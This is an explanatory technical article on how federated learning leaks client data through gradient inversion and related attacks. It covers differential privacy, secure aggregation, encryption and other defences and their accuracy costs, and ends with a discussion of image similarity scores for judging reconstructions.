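# Privacy defences and model accuracy in federated learning: what evaluations measure and what they miss

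## What does federated learning reveal about a client's data?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many people or organisations, without copying the data to a single place. Each participant, called a client, trains the model on its own records and sends only the changes to the model to a central server. The server merges the changes from many clients into a better model and sends that out again. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) at Google named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, because the photos people take and the text they type would make excellent training data, but many people would rather not have either stored in a company's data centre. Google, Apple and Meta have since built production systems, as Daly, Eichner and colleagues (2024) recount in *Federated Learning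 in Practice*, and hospitals and banks have adopted the idea for records that law or contract prevents them from pooling.

The privacy argument for federated learning is that a client sends an update instead of its data. The update is either a gradient or the change in the client's model weights, and it can never hold more information than the data behind it. McMahan and colleagues expected it to hold much less in general. They are probably right, but an update computed from a thousand photographs could hold much less information than the full set and still include one of the photographs. A footnote in their paper gives an example of an update that reveals private data. Suppose the model has one input for every word in the vocabulary, and that input is zero unless the user has typed the word. The gradient is then non-zero only at the words the user typed, so anyone who sees it can list them,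 though not in order.

### One round of training

A round begins when the server sends the current model, a long list of numbers called weights, to some of the available clients. Each client runs the model on its own examples and measures the error, or loss. It then computes the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased. Moving the weights a little against the gradient slightly improves the model on that client's data. The server averages the clients' results, counting clients with more examples more heavily, and starts the next round from the average. Training on phones typically takes 500 to 10,000 rounds, according to the 2019 survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*.

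What the client sends back depends on the algorithm. In federated SGD (stochastic gradient descent), it computes a single gradient over its data and sends that to the server, which updates the model. In federated averaging, the client takes many steps, each on a small batch of examples, and sends the final weights. McMahan and colleagues introduced federated averaging to save communication, and in their experiments it needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds. It also makes an attacker's work harder. A client with 600 examples that works in batches of 50 and goes through its data five times takes 60 steps. The server knows the weights at which the client computed its first gradient but has to guess the other 59 sets.

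What federated learning reveals also depends on the number and kind of clients. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* separates "cross-device" training, with up to ten billion phones or other devices, from "cross-silo" training, typically among 2 to 100 organisations. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives a cross-device example. Google trained a Japanese language model for its phone keyboard, Gboard, in 3,000 rounds over 38 days, with 6,500 phones in each round and 8.5 million devices contributing in total. The paper also describes the replacement for that system, in which phones upload encrypted training data to sealed hardware on the server side. The phone no longer computes a gradient, so it sends no update that could be attacked, and the protection depends on the hardware instead.

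Garcia-Dias, Triay Bagur and colleagues (2026) linked one site in Britain and one in Thailand, using synthetic chest X-rays (*Making Cross-Continental Federated Learning Repeatable with FLIP*). Weight updates, patient counts, performance scores and logs leave each site, but images do not. Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025) interviewed 21 people who work on federations of organisations and describe adoption as limited (*Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*).

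A phone will probably join a given training task once, as one of thousands, but a hospital can take part in every round under its own name, so the server collects a series of updates from the same records. If only two hospitals take part, each can work out the other's contribution by subtracting its own from the new average, provided it knows how the two were weighted.

### The leak in a single layer

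The simplest leak takes a few lines of arithmetic. Consider one neuron in a fully connected layer, where every neuron receives every input number. The neuron multiplies each input by a weight and adds a constant, the bias:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

The symbol δ denotes the rate at which the loss changes with z. A small increase in b raises z by the same amount, so the gradient for the bias is δ. A small increase in w₁ raises z by x₁ times as much, so the gradient for w₁ is δx₁, and likewise the gradient for w₂ is δx₂. Each weight's gradient is therefore the bias gradient times that weight's input.

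If a client's private input is (0.2, 0.9), perhaps the brightness of two pixels, and the bias gradient is 0.5, the client sends weight gradients of 0.1 and 0.45 along with the 0.5. The server divides each weight gradient by the bias gradient and gets 0.2 and 0.9, which is exactly the input. It doesn't need the label or any knowledge of the rest of the network.

The division fails only if δ is zero. This happens with the common ReLU neuron, which has zero output and zero gradient whenever its total is negative. In *Inverting Gradients*, Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020) proved a more general result. If a network begins with fully connected layers, at least one of them with a bias, and the loss has a nonzero derivative with respect to at least one output of each, then the network's gradients for a single input determine that input uniquely.

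Real updates average gradients over a batch, which helps protect individual examples. If the batch contains a second example, (0.8, 0.1), with a bias gradient of 0.3, its weight gradients are 0.24 and 0.03. The client sends the averages over both examples, which are 0.17 and 0.24 for the weights and 0.4 for the bias. Dividing the weight averages by the bias average gives (0.425, 0.6), a blend of 62.5% (0.2, 0.9) and 37.5% (0.8, 0.1), in proportion to their bias gradients.

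The blend looks as much like a pair of pixel brightnesses as the true inputs do, so the attacker can't tell by looking which is correct. Diana, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *No More Guessing* that most attacks give the attacker no way to tell a true recovery from a false one. A person can often judge a recovered photograph by looking at it, but looking doesn't help much with a row of ages and incomes.

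Still, a layer has many neurons, and each responds to only some examples. When a neuron responds to just one example in the batch, its ratio equals that example, unmixed with the others.

### Searching for the input of a deep network

Most image models do not start with a fully connected layer. They usually end with one, so division recovers some internal features and not the picture. For these networks the attacker searches. It starts from random noise x and a label y, runs them through the same model, and compares the resulting gradient with the observed one, g. Then it adjusts x to bring the two closer, and repeats. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, write the general objective in a form close to this:

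find the x that minimises D(∇L(x, y), g) + λ·ω(x)

Here ∇L(x, y) is the gradient that the candidate would produce, and D is a distance between gradients. The term ω(x) penalises candidates that look unlike real data, and λ sets the penalty's weight. The penalty is one way the attack uses the attacker's prior, meaning what the attacker knew about the data before seeing any update.

Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, used plain squared distance and no penalty. Their search rebuilt small images almost perfectly, and in thirty iterations it turned gibberish into a nearly exact copy of a conference's call for papers. The conditions favoured the attacker, since the networks had random, untrained weights and those used for images had smooth neurons instead of the usual ReLU ones. Batches contained at most eight images.

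*iDLG* (Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen, 2020) made the search easier by showing that an attacker can work out the label of a single example from the signs of the last layer's gradients. This works because, with the standard classification loss, raising the correct class's score lowers the loss, while raising any other class's score increases it.

Geiping and colleagues then extended the attack to realistic networks. They compared only the directions of the two gradients, not their lengths, which mostly reflect how far training has gone. They also penalised abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. The attack recovered recognisable full-size photographs from a trained 152-layer network, but results varied by image. Two pictures of a tench came out clearly, while almost nothing of a black swan picture was recovered. When the gradient was averaged over 100 small images, most reconstructions were unrecognisable,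 but a handful were clear.

Geiping and colleagues also attacked federated averaging, by replaying the client's local steps on a candidate image and matching the client's whole update. With one image, 100 local steps did not degrade the reconstruction. Five years later, Guo and colleagues found that federated averaging with realistic local training resists this kind of search without an added defence. I think the two findings are compatible because Geiping and colleagues used an untrained network and at most eight images per client in those experiments.

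### What the server may do, and three families of attack

All of this assumes an honest-but-curious server, which follows the protocol, sends out the real model and averages updates correctly, but may store and analyse every update it receives. Daly and colleagues, in the 2024 paper, give the practical example of an intruder who can read what a server holds but cannot deploy new code on it. A malicious server changes the model or the protocol so that updates leak more information.

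*Dealing Doubt* (Shi, Kotevska and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2021 attack that sorts a batch by a simple quantity such as brightness. In the two-pixel example, suppose the server sets one neuron to respond to inputs with an average brightness above 0.4, and another to those above 0.5. The input (0.2, 0.9) averages 0.55 and triggers both neurons. The input (0.8, 0.1) averages 0.45 and triggers only the lower-threshold neuron. Dividing the higher-threshold neuron's weight gradients by its bias gradient returns (0.2, 0.9). Subtracting its gradients from the other neuron's and then dividing in the same way returns (0.8, 0.1), provided the server has arranged the later layers so that, for each example, both neurons' outputs affect the loss equally. With enough thresholds, the method scales to large batches.

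Surveys usually sort attacks into three families. The optimisation family, which uses the search described above, relies least on outside resources but becomes less effective as batches and images get larger.

Generative attacks use a model that has already learned what the data look like. In *Gradient Inversion with Generative Image Prior*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2021) argued that a gradient is often insufficient without prior knowledge, and used an image generator to provide that knowledge. The attacker then searches over the generator's few input numbers, which is far easier than searching over every pixel. *GUIDE* (2025) describes more recent attacks that use diffusion models, which turn noise into an image in small steps, with the observed gradient guiding each step. However, a generator can produce a convincing picture whatever the gradient contains. Guo and colleagues found that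 searching over a generator's inputs recovers an image's general content but not its original pixels.

Closed-form attacks calculate the input directly, as the division does. *Uncovering Privacy Vulnerabilities through Analytical Gradient Inversion Attacks* (Eltaras, Malluhi and colleagues, 2025) extends them to convolutional layers, which scan an image with small filters. In an attack by Diana and colleagues, a malicious server shifts its neurons' thresholds from round to round until each record is isolated, and an algebraic test certifies when this has happened. An earlier version of this attack recovered up to 1,024 images from one batch in ten rounds.

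Guo and colleagues treat closed-form attacks as the work of a malicious server, but Diana and colleagues cite closed-form methods that work for an honest-but-curious server on batches of up to 200, as long as the batch has fewer examples than each example has input numbers. Guo and colleagues also think clients would easily notice a tampered model. Carletti, Foggia and colleagues (2025) reviewed 107 publications in *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge", a critical survey) and conclude that newer attacks change the model in ways that are hard to detect.

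### Four things an attacker can infer

An attacker could learn about a client's data in several ways, for example when a hospital trains on its patients' files. Reconstruction produces an estimate of a training example, such as one patient's X-ray. In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether the hospital trained on it, which can itself be revealing if the model concerns a cancer clinic. Attribute inference uses part of a person's record, such as age, postcode and medication, to deduce a missing sensitive feature, such as HIV status. Property inference concerns the client's dataset as a whole, so the attacker might learn what share of the hospital's patients are on dialysis without learning anything about a named patient.

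Researchers use these terms differently. Zhu and colleagues, for example, use "property inference" to mean detecting whether a batch contains a record with a certain property. In another *SoK*, Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022) tried to make such definitions consistent by writing them as games, a method from cryptography in which an adversary with stated knowledge has to guess a secret.

An attacker can pursue any of these aims through the updates or through the finished model. The server, or someone who has broken into it, can see the updates, while the finished model may be on millions of phones. The finished model is a poorer source for reconstruction, since Geiping and colleagues note that training images are generally hard to recover from a deep network's weights without extra information. Daly and colleagues (2024) treat hiding the updates and anonymising the released model as separate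 aims that need separate tools. A protocol that shows the server only the sum of thousands of updates does not change the final model, which still contains anything it has memorised. Noise that the server adds after receiving the updates protects people from those who use the model, but not from the server, which has already seen every update unprotected.

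## How do the defences work, and why do they cost accuracy?

Gradient inversion is possible because a client's update depends closely on its data, and training relies on the same dependence. Suppose a client sends an altered update g′ instead of its true gradient g. A small step of size η against g′ lowers the client's loss by about η(g·g′), where g·g′ is the sum of the products of their matching entries. A defence reduces accuracy only slightly if it keeps this sum high while disrupting the attacker's attempt to match the gradient. Most defences change the update, the model or the training data, but cryptographic ones hide each update from the server without changing any of these.

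### Pruning small entries

Zhu and colleagues tested pruning in the same paper as their attack. The client sets the gradient entries with the smallest absolute values to zero and sends the rest unchanged. In the earlier example, the client with the input (0.2, 0.9) has gradients of 0.1 and 0.45 for the weights and 0.5 for the bias. Pruning the 0.1 lowers the sum g·g′ from 0.4625 to 0.4525, or about 2%, because small entries add little to it. The attacker can no longer recover the first pixel but can still recover the second exactly by dividing 0.45 by 0.5.

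Pruning does more harm to attacks that search for an input, because they try to match the zeros as if they were real gradient values. Zhu and colleagues saw obvious artefacts in the reconstructed images when clients pruned 20% of the gradient entries, and the images were unrecognisable above that level. But pruning adds no randomness, so, as *Optimal Defenses Against Gradient Reconstruction Attacks* (2024) explains, an accurate reconstruction remains possible in theory if more entries survive than the input has values. For example, after 99% pruning, the gradient of a model with 11.2 million parameters keeps 112,000 entries, more than the 3,072 values in a 32-by-32-pixel colour image.

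Pruning hurts training because weights with small gradients get no update. Ren and Zhang (2026) prove in *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* that training with pruning still reaches the same final loss when the loss is convex (bowl-shaped), since even changing one weight at a time eventually reaches the minimum. But the loss of a deep network is not convex, and reaching the minimum may take many more rounds. A common remedy is for the client to save what it pruned and add it to its next update. This recovers most of the accuracy, but the server then receives the missing information later, and a phone that takes part only once never sends it.

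### Adding noise

The client can instead add a random number to every entry, usually drawn from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution centred on zero. If it adds 0.08, −0.05 and −0.1 to the three gradients above, it sends 0.18, 0.40 and 0.40. The attacker's division then gives (0.45, 1.0) instead of (0.2, 0.9).

The noise averages to zero over many rounds, so the model moves in the right direction on average, but each step is inaccurate. Zhu and colleagues tested noise levels that increased tenfold at a time. The lowest one that stopped their attack, a variance of 0.01, cut accuracy on a 100-class image task from 76.3% to 45.3%.

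Noise alone gives no guarantee, because nothing limits the size of a gradient. An unusual example can produce entries a hundred times larger than the noise. DP-SGD therefore limits the size first. It computes each example's gradient gᵢ separately and measures its norm ‖gᵢ‖, which is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If the norm exceeds a chosen limit C, it scales the gradient down to length C. Then it adds up the clipped gradients of the batch, adds noise once, and divides by the number of examples, B:

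g′ = (1/B) · ( Σ gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + noise )

Each entry of the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σC, where C is the most that one example can contribute. The noise multiplier σ sets the size of the noise relative to C.

Clipping can reduce accuracy even before noise is added. Suppose a model has one weight, and nine examples have a gradient of +1 while a tenth, which the model gets badly wrong, has −12. The true average is −0.3. With a clipping threshold of C = 1, the average becomes +0.8, so the update moves the weight in the wrong direction. A larger C distorts the average less, but the noise grows in proportion to C.

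### What differential privacy promises

Clipping and noise together give differential privacy. Call the whole training procedure M, and let its output be everything that the attacker sees. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one person's contribution. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Suppose an attacker would see a certain result 1% of the time when Ana's record is absent. With ε = 1, adding the record can raise that to at most e × 1%, or about 2.7%, plus δ. With ε = 8, the factor is nearly 3,000, so the probability could rise to 100%. δ allows for rare outputs that break the limit, and is usually set well below one divided by the number of records.

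The meaning of ε also depends on how a paper defines "differ". In some papers D′ lacks one record, and in others it has one record replaced with another. Removing a record shifts the clipped sum by at most C, but replacing one can shift it by up to 2C, so the same ε needs twice the noise under the second definition.

Another unit, ρ, comes from a variant named zero-concentrated differential privacy. It bounds the Rényi divergence, a family of measures of how far apart two probability distributions are, between the outputs for D and D′: the divergence of order α must be at most ρα, for every α above 1. This looks more awkward than ε but makes the bookkeeping simple. One release with Gaussian noise costs ρ = 1/(2σ²), and the costs of successive releases add up. To convert the total, use

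ε = ρ + 2√(ρ · ln(1/δ))

With σ = 1 and δ = 0.00001, using a person's data in one round gives ρ = 0.5 and ε of about 5.3. Using the data in ten rounds gives ρ = 5 and ε of about 20. Extra rounds therefore weaken the privacy guarantee, even if each round adds the same noise.

Designers of real systems limit how often a device takes part, which reduces the accuracy loss for a given level of privacy. In Google's earlier keyboard system, a phone could contribute only once in a set period, such as 144 hours. Daly and colleagues describe how Google computed the ρ-style guarantee from the most rounds one device could have joined and the smallest gap between them. Choosing participants at random and keeping the choice secret reduces the accuracy loss further, but a server can't easily choose at random among phones that come and go.

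### One example or one client

DP-SGD as described protects single examples. Client-level privacy applies the same steps to whole updates. Each client trains locally and clips its entire update to norm at most C, and noise is added to the sum of the clipped updates. D and D′ then differ in all of one client's data.

Example-level privacy is much weaker than client-level privacy at the same ε. If a client holds 600 examples, an example-level ε of 1 guarantees only ε = 600 for the whole client, since the effect can multiply with every record that changes. The accounting also differs, as Rangwala, Sinnott and Buyya (2025) note in *Topology-Aware Differential Privacy in Hierarchical Federated Learning*. A client-level scheme releases one noisy update per round, regardless of how many local steps produced it, whereas in example-level DP-SGD every local step counts as a release.

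DP methods also differ in who adds the noise. In central DP, the server adds it to the sum, so clients have to trust the server with their raw updates. In local DP, each client adds enough noise to protect its own update before sending it. In distributed DP, each client adds a small share of noise, and the shares add up to the noise that a trusted server would have used.

### Noise against signal: an example

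In one example, 1,000 clients take part in a round of training for a model with 11.2 million parameters, about the size of ResNet-18, a standard image network. The clipping norm C and the noise multiplier σ are both 1.

If the server adds the noise once, each of the 11.2 million entries of the sum receives a random number with standard deviation 1. The norm of d such numbers is about √d, here 3,347. The server then divides the sum by 1,000, which leaves noise with a norm of about 3.3. The signal is the average of 1,000 updates, each with a norm of at most 1, so its norm is at most 1. It reaches 1 only if all the clients send the same full-length update.

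If each client adds that much noise to its own update, the server adds up 1,000 independent random lists. Independent noise partly cancels, so the sum's noise is √1,000, or about 32, times as large as one client's. After division by 1,000, the averaged noise has a norm of about 106. *Advancing Practical Homomorphic Encryption for Federated Learning* (2025) gives the same rule: the noise grows with √n in a sum over n clients and shrinks with √n in an average. The general formulas are

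server adds noise once: σC√d / n

each client adds noise: σC√d / √n

Rangwala and colleagues attribute the factor of √n between them to the deployment not relying on the aggregator to add the noise.

It may seem odd that a model can learn at all from an update in which the noise is 3.3 times as long as the signal. The reason is that the noise spreads over 11.2 million directions, and only about 0.001 of it lies along the signal. The sum g·g′ hardly changes. Most of the damage comes from curvature. If the loss surface bends upwards, a random sideways move tends to raise the loss, and a longer move raises it more. Let l be the greatest curvature of the loss. A standard inequality, which Ren and Zhang also use, then limits the average change in loss after a step of size η to at most

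−η‖g‖² + (l/2) · η² · (‖g‖² + ‖noise‖²)

The server can best limit the damage by shortening the step. With the best step size η, the guaranteed fall in loss is the noise-free one divided by 1 + ‖noise‖²/‖g‖². For a signal of norm 1, the divisor is about 12 if the server adds the noise and about 11,000 if each client does. The loss of a real network curves sharply in only a few directions, so the true penalty is smaller than this worst case. But slower progress means more rounds, which use up more of the privacy budget or require more noise.

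The formulas also show why the number of clients matters. With 10,000 clients and noise added once, the noise norm is 0.33 and the penalty almost disappears. If each client adds its own noise, a round would need a million clients to bring the norm down even to 3.3. For ten hospitals that want client-level privacy and have a trusted server, the noise norm is 335. They could settle for example-level privacy, but a hospital that runs DP-SGD in batches of 64 still gets noise of norm 52 in each step.

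Model size matters because the noise grows with √d, while clipping sets the same limit on the signal for a model of any size. A model a hundred times smaller has a tenth of the noise. This favours small models, or large ones in which clients train only a small part, though a small model may be less accurate to begin with. Changing C alone doesn't help, because it scales the noise and the limit on the signal equally.

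The amount of noise each participant needs to add depends on how many updates the system combines before the attacker sees anything. Rangwala and colleagues study federations in which regional aggregators pass only a combined update upwards, such as banks grouped by country. A bank that shares a region with two others needs less noise than a bank alone in its region. If every bank adds the same amount, it has to be enough to protect the bank that is alone, so the others add more than they need. The paper shows how to lower the noise in regions with more banks. This assumes that the attacker is above the regional aggregator, because the aggregator itself sees each member's update.

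### Secure aggregation

Distributed DP gets the smaller noise without a trusted server, but the server must see only the sum of the clients' updates. If 1,000 clients share the noise in the example, each adds noise with 1/1,000 of the variance, and the sum has the same noise as a single central draw. *Federated Differentially Private Optimization via Low-Rank Preconditioning* (2026) divides the noise this way. But one client's update on its own has a noise multiplier of only 0.03, which means ρ = 500, or practically no protection.

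Secure aggregation arranges this with masks that cancel. Suppose clients A, B and C hold the values 5, 3 and 4. A and B secretly agree on the number 20, A and C on −11, and B and C on 8. In each pair, one client adds the number and the other subtracts it:

- A sends 5 + 20 − 11 = 14
- B sends 3 − 20 + 8 = −9
- C sends 4 + 11 − 8 = 7

The server adds up 14, −9 and 7 and gets 12, which is the true total, but no single message reveals a client's value. Real protocols mask every entry of the update this way, using whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit, so a masked entry looks completely random. Clients can scale and round their updates to whole numbers, which loses a little precision, though Zhu and colleagues saw the need for whole numbers as a serious obstacle in 2019. Google's earlier system combined secure aggregation with distributed DP.

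Each pair of clients agrees on one secret and feeds it to a generator that produces the same random-looking numbers on both devices, so the clients don't have to send the masks. In *SecFD-FL* (2026), a system that forecasts demand for charging electric cars, five clients exchange 640 bytes of secrets at the start, while training takes 89.4 MB of traffic. A client needs about 10 milliseconds per round to make its masks.

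That adds little overhead because five clients form only ten pairs. A round of 6,500 phones has about 21 million pairs. If a phone drops out after the others have added their masks, the masks no longer cancel and the protocol has to repair the sum. The sum also loses that phone's share of any distributed noise. *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026) reports that the basic protocol's overhead rose substantially with the number of clients in simulations of up to 70, and that protection against a malicious server added even more. *DisAgg* (2026) avoids masks by having clients send pieces of their updates to a small group of other clients, who add them up. With more than 10,000 clients, this ran at least three times as fast as the best earlier protocol.

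Secure aggregation barely affects accuracy, but without added noise it gives no differential privacy guarantee, because the exact sum and the final model are as exposed as before.

Sealed hardware is another way to get central noise without trusting the operator. Google's new keyboard system runs the program that clips and adds noise inside such hardware, and outsiders can inspect the program's code. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current sealed hardware has known security limitations.

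### Homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on numbers it cannot read. The clients encrypt their updates, the server adds up the encrypted versions, and decrypting the result gives the sum of the originals. *BlindFL* (Gronberg, Saebo and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical arrangement. A separate key distributor gives the clients a public key to encrypt their updates. Once all the clients have sent their updates, the distributor gives them the private key to decrypt the result. The server computes the weighted average without being able to read any update or the model.

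The clients see the model because they decrypt it every round. A client attacking the others can study the global model and send crafted updates to make it leak more. All the clients also hold the same private key, so any client that passed it to the server would expose every update the server had stored from that round.

Homomorphic encryption mainly increases computation and network traffic, and rounding changes accuracy only slightly. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning using Hybrid Homomorphic Encryption* (2026) gives two causes of the overhead. Encrypted numbers take up much more space than plain ones, and each operation increases a small error inside the encrypted number, which can't be decrypted if the error grows too large. This error is part of the encryption scheme and is unrelated to the noise added in differential privacy. In *FedHENet* (2026), encryption made each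 client's message 2.25 times as large and added less than 5% to computing time. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Differential Privacy and Homomorphic Encryption* (2026), a study of heart disease prediction, reports encrypted updates of 1.8 KB for a simple statistical model and 5.4 MB for a neural network.

BlindFL reduces the overhead by having each client send only part of its model. For example, if a model has 20 weight matrices, and the server picks ten clients and needs two copies of each matrix, each client sends four matrices. Each client then sends a fifth of its model, but the server averages each matrix over two clients instead of ten.

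### Noise that shrinks with the gradient

Ren and Zhang observe that gradients shrink as the model improves, while the noise in DP-SGD stays the same size. Late in training the noise swamps the gradients, and the model hovers around a good solution without settling. Their analysis shows that unless the learning rate falls, a gap in the final loss remains however long training continues.

The NODE defence (near orthogonal gradient projection) makes the noise proportional to the gradient. The client draws a random list with as many entries as its gradient g and removes any part that points along g, which leaves noise at right angles to the gradient. It then scales the noise to a fixed multiple of the gradient's length ‖g‖ and adds it to g. The client sets the multiple by choosing the cosine similarity between the true gradient and the one it sends, which is 1 for lists that point the same way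 and 0 for lists at right angles. With a cosine of 0.2, the noise is 4.9 times as long as the gradient.

Because the noise is at right angles to g, the dot product g·g′ is exactly what it would be without the defence. This makes little difference in a large network, where random noise is nearly at right angles to any given direction anyway. In the 11.2-million-parameter model, only about one part in 3,300 of random noise would point along the gradient. Most of NODE's advantage over fixed noise must therefore come from the scaling.

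*CENSOR* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) goes further and sends only a direction at right angles to the gradient. The client samples several such directions and keeps one that lowers the loss. Because g·g′ is zero, any progress depends on finding such a direction by chance. Ren and Zhang prove that if the loss is convex, no step at right angles to the gradient can lower it.

Ren and Zhang also state a theorem that NODE has the same privacy budget as DP-SGD with a noise multiplier of 4.9/b (for a cosine of 0.2), if no example's gradient is more than b times as long as the average gradient. That condition is hard to meet late in training, when the examples' gradients largely cancel and their average becomes much shorter than the individual gradients. The two methods also add very different amounts of noise. In the example model, DP-SGD with a multiplier of 4.9 adds noise about 16,400 times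 as long as the clipping norm, while NODE adds noise 4.9 times as long as the gradient. NODE may well defeat gradient inversion with that much noise, but it should not be credited with the DP guarantee.

### Changing one layer

Soteria alters the update of a single layer. *Provable Defense against Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning from Representation Perspective* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2020) argues that the main leak is in the fully connected layers, where the division attack works. In a deep network, the attack recovers only the features that earlier layers computed from the image, but these are often enough to rebuild the image.

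For each training example, the client runs the model normally and computes all the gradients. It then estimates how much changing each feature would change the reconstructed image. It sets the most revealing features to zero and recomputes the gradient of that one layer as if they had been zero all along, leaving the other gradients unchanged.

This should reduce accuracy only slightly because the layers that extract the features train as usual. But the zeros stop some of the chosen layer's weights from learning from that example. If the same features were the most revealing in example after example, the weights attached to them would hardly train. The client must also compute how every feature depends on the input, which takes many extra passes through the network for each example.

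*PRECODE* (Scheliga, Mäder and Seeland, 2021) instead changes the model, inserting a random bottleneck between the layers that extract features and the final classification layer. A first added layer turns the features into 256 averages and 256 spreads. The model draws 256 random numbers with those averages and spreads, and a second added layer turns them back into a list of features for the classifier. The gradients therefore depend on a random draw that the attacker doesn't know. The model makes a new draw each time the attacker tests a candidate image, so even the correct image would give a different gradient.

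The classifier has to learn from these noisy features, which lowers its accuracy somewhat. The training loss also includes a term that pulls the averages towards 0 and the spreads towards 1, which limits how much information gets through the bottleneck.

Later attacks got past both defences, according to *Gradient Obfuscation Gives a False Sense of Security in Federated Learning* (2022). *Privacy Preserving Federated Learning with Convolutional Variational Bottlenecks* (2023) concludes that PRECODE's random layer has to sit near the start of the network to protect the data. Moving it there adds many more weights, because early layers have far more features than late ones. The two added layers need about 0.4 million weights at a late layer with 512 features, but about 50 million at an early layer with 65,536 features, which is over four times as many as the whole example model. The paper proposes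 a convolutional bottleneck that needs far fewer.

### Mixing the inputs

A client can also disguise its data before computing gradients. MixUp, which was first developed to improve accuracy, trains the model on blends of images. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the inputs (0.2, 0.9) and (0.8, 0.1) become (0.44, 0.58), and the client blends their labels in the same proportions. Even a perfect gradient inversion would recover only the blended data.

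*InstaHide* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2020) shows that blending images is not enough to hide them. When pixel values are centred on zero, the products of matching pixels in two unrelated images add up to roughly zero. If two blends share an image, the total is clearly above zero, so an attacker can find all the blends that contain one private image and average them to reveal it. Blending with public images fails in a similar way. If a blend includes three images from a public library of a million, an attacker can test the million images one at a time instead of trying about 10¹⁸ combinations.

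InstaHide also blends images, typically four, but the client then flips the sign of each pixel at random. A blended pixel of −0.3 becomes 0.3 half of the time, so the attacker learns only its absolute value. The client draws new companion images and new signs every time it uses an image. In the version that Huang and colleagues recommend, two of the blended images are private and the rest come from a public collection.

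The network now has to learn from blended images with scrambled colours, which gets harder as the client blends more images together. The model also adapts to these altered images. It can still classify ordinary small images well, but larger ones need the same blending and scrambling at the time of use, typically with the results averaged over ten random versions. InstaHide doesn't hide the labels. Huang and colleagues also added a note that a newly published attack had cast doubt on their security analysis.

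### Sharing a network that generates the weights

HyperFL++, described in *A Novel Federated Learning Framework for Defending Against Gradient Inversion Attacks* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026), changes what clients share. It splits each client's model into a feature extractor and a classifier and keeps the classifier on the client. A second network, the hypernetwork, generates the feature extractor's weights from a list of 128 numbers that is private to the client. Clients train all these parts but send only the hypernetwork's weights to the server for averaging.

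To test a candidate image, an attacker must compute the gradient it would produce, which depends on the classifier and the private list. The paper argues that searching for all three at once is practically impossible. However, the shared weights are not completely separated from the data. The last layer of a simple hypernetwork multiplies a few hidden values by a table of weights. After a single training step, each row of the table's gradient is the feature extractor's gradient multiplied by one of the hidden values, so the server could recover the direction of the feature extractor's gradient. HyperFL++ clients take many steps before they send anything, and compression obscures the pattern further. Most of the protection against a search therefore comes from the private classifier and the long local training. The paper offers no guarantee comparable to differential privacy.

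The main drawback is size. An earlier version sent 6.9 million numbers per round for an image network with 106,400 parameters. HyperFL++ compresses the hypernetwork by building each row of the table from two short lists, multiplying every number in one by every number in the other. For a layer with 10,000 weights and 64 hidden values, the table shrinks from 640,000 numbers to 12,800. This restricts the weights the hypernetwork can generate, which may limit what the model can learn. Each client also ends up with its own model, which can raise accuracy when clients' data differ. But a new client can't use the shared part until it has trained its own classifier and private list.

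## How is a reconstruction scored, and does the score track what leaks?

Most of these defences come without a formal guarantee, so researchers usually test them by attacking them. They compute an update from images they already have, with the defence switched on, then run a gradient inversion attack and measure how closely the result resembles the original. They treat low similarity as good privacy. This can mislead in both directions, because a reconstruction can have low similarity and still show who is in the picture, or have high similarity only because the attacker already knew what such pictures look like.

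### Five scores for images

The simplest score is mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between matching pixels. If an image has n pixel values between 0 and 1, with x for the original and x̂ for the reconstruction,

MSE = (1/n) · Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) expresses the same number in decibels. For pixels on this scale, *LightSplit* (2026) gives it as

PSNR = −10 · log₁₀(MSE)

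A higher PSNR means a closer match, and halving every error adds about 6 dB.

Suppose a reconstruction matches a photograph except that every pixel is 0.1 too bright, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its MSE is 0.01 and its PSNR is 20 dB, and anyone could recognise the person in it. A second reconstruction is exact except in the 5% of pixels that hold the face, which are each off by 0.3, some too bright and some too dark. Its MSE is 0.05 × 0.09 = 0.0045, which gives a PSNR of about 23.5 dB. By PSNR the second image leaks more, although it no longer shows who the person is.

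PSNR also gives a score above zero to an attacker who knows nothing and submits a plain mid-grey image. On a pixel scale of 0 to 1, no pixel is off by more than 0.5, so the MSE is at most 0.25 and the PSNR at least 6 dB. A flat image at a photograph's average brightness gets about 12 dB if the photograph's pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25, which is fairly typical.

Structural similarity (SSIM) compares the two images, x and y, one small window at a time. In each window it uses the average brightness μ, the contrast σ (the standard deviation) and the covariance σₓᵧ, which measures whether the two sets of pixels rise and fall together:

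SSIM = (2μₓμᵧ + c₁)(2σₓᵧ + c₂) / ((μₓ² + μᵧ² + c₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + c₂))

The constants c₁ and c₂ are tiny and prevent division by zero. The final score is the average over all windows, and identical images score 1.

A uniform brightness shift doesn't change contrast or covariance, so only the brightness terms matter. In a window with an average of 0.5, the shifted photograph scores 0.60/0.61, or 0.98. In a dark window with an average of 0.1, it scores about 0.8. In the photograph with the ruined face, about 95% of windows are perfect, so the average is still about 0.95 even if every window on the face scores zero. SSIM therefore correctly ranks the shifted photograph above the one with the ruined face if the photograph is fairly bright, but wrongly ranks it below if the photograph is mostly dark.

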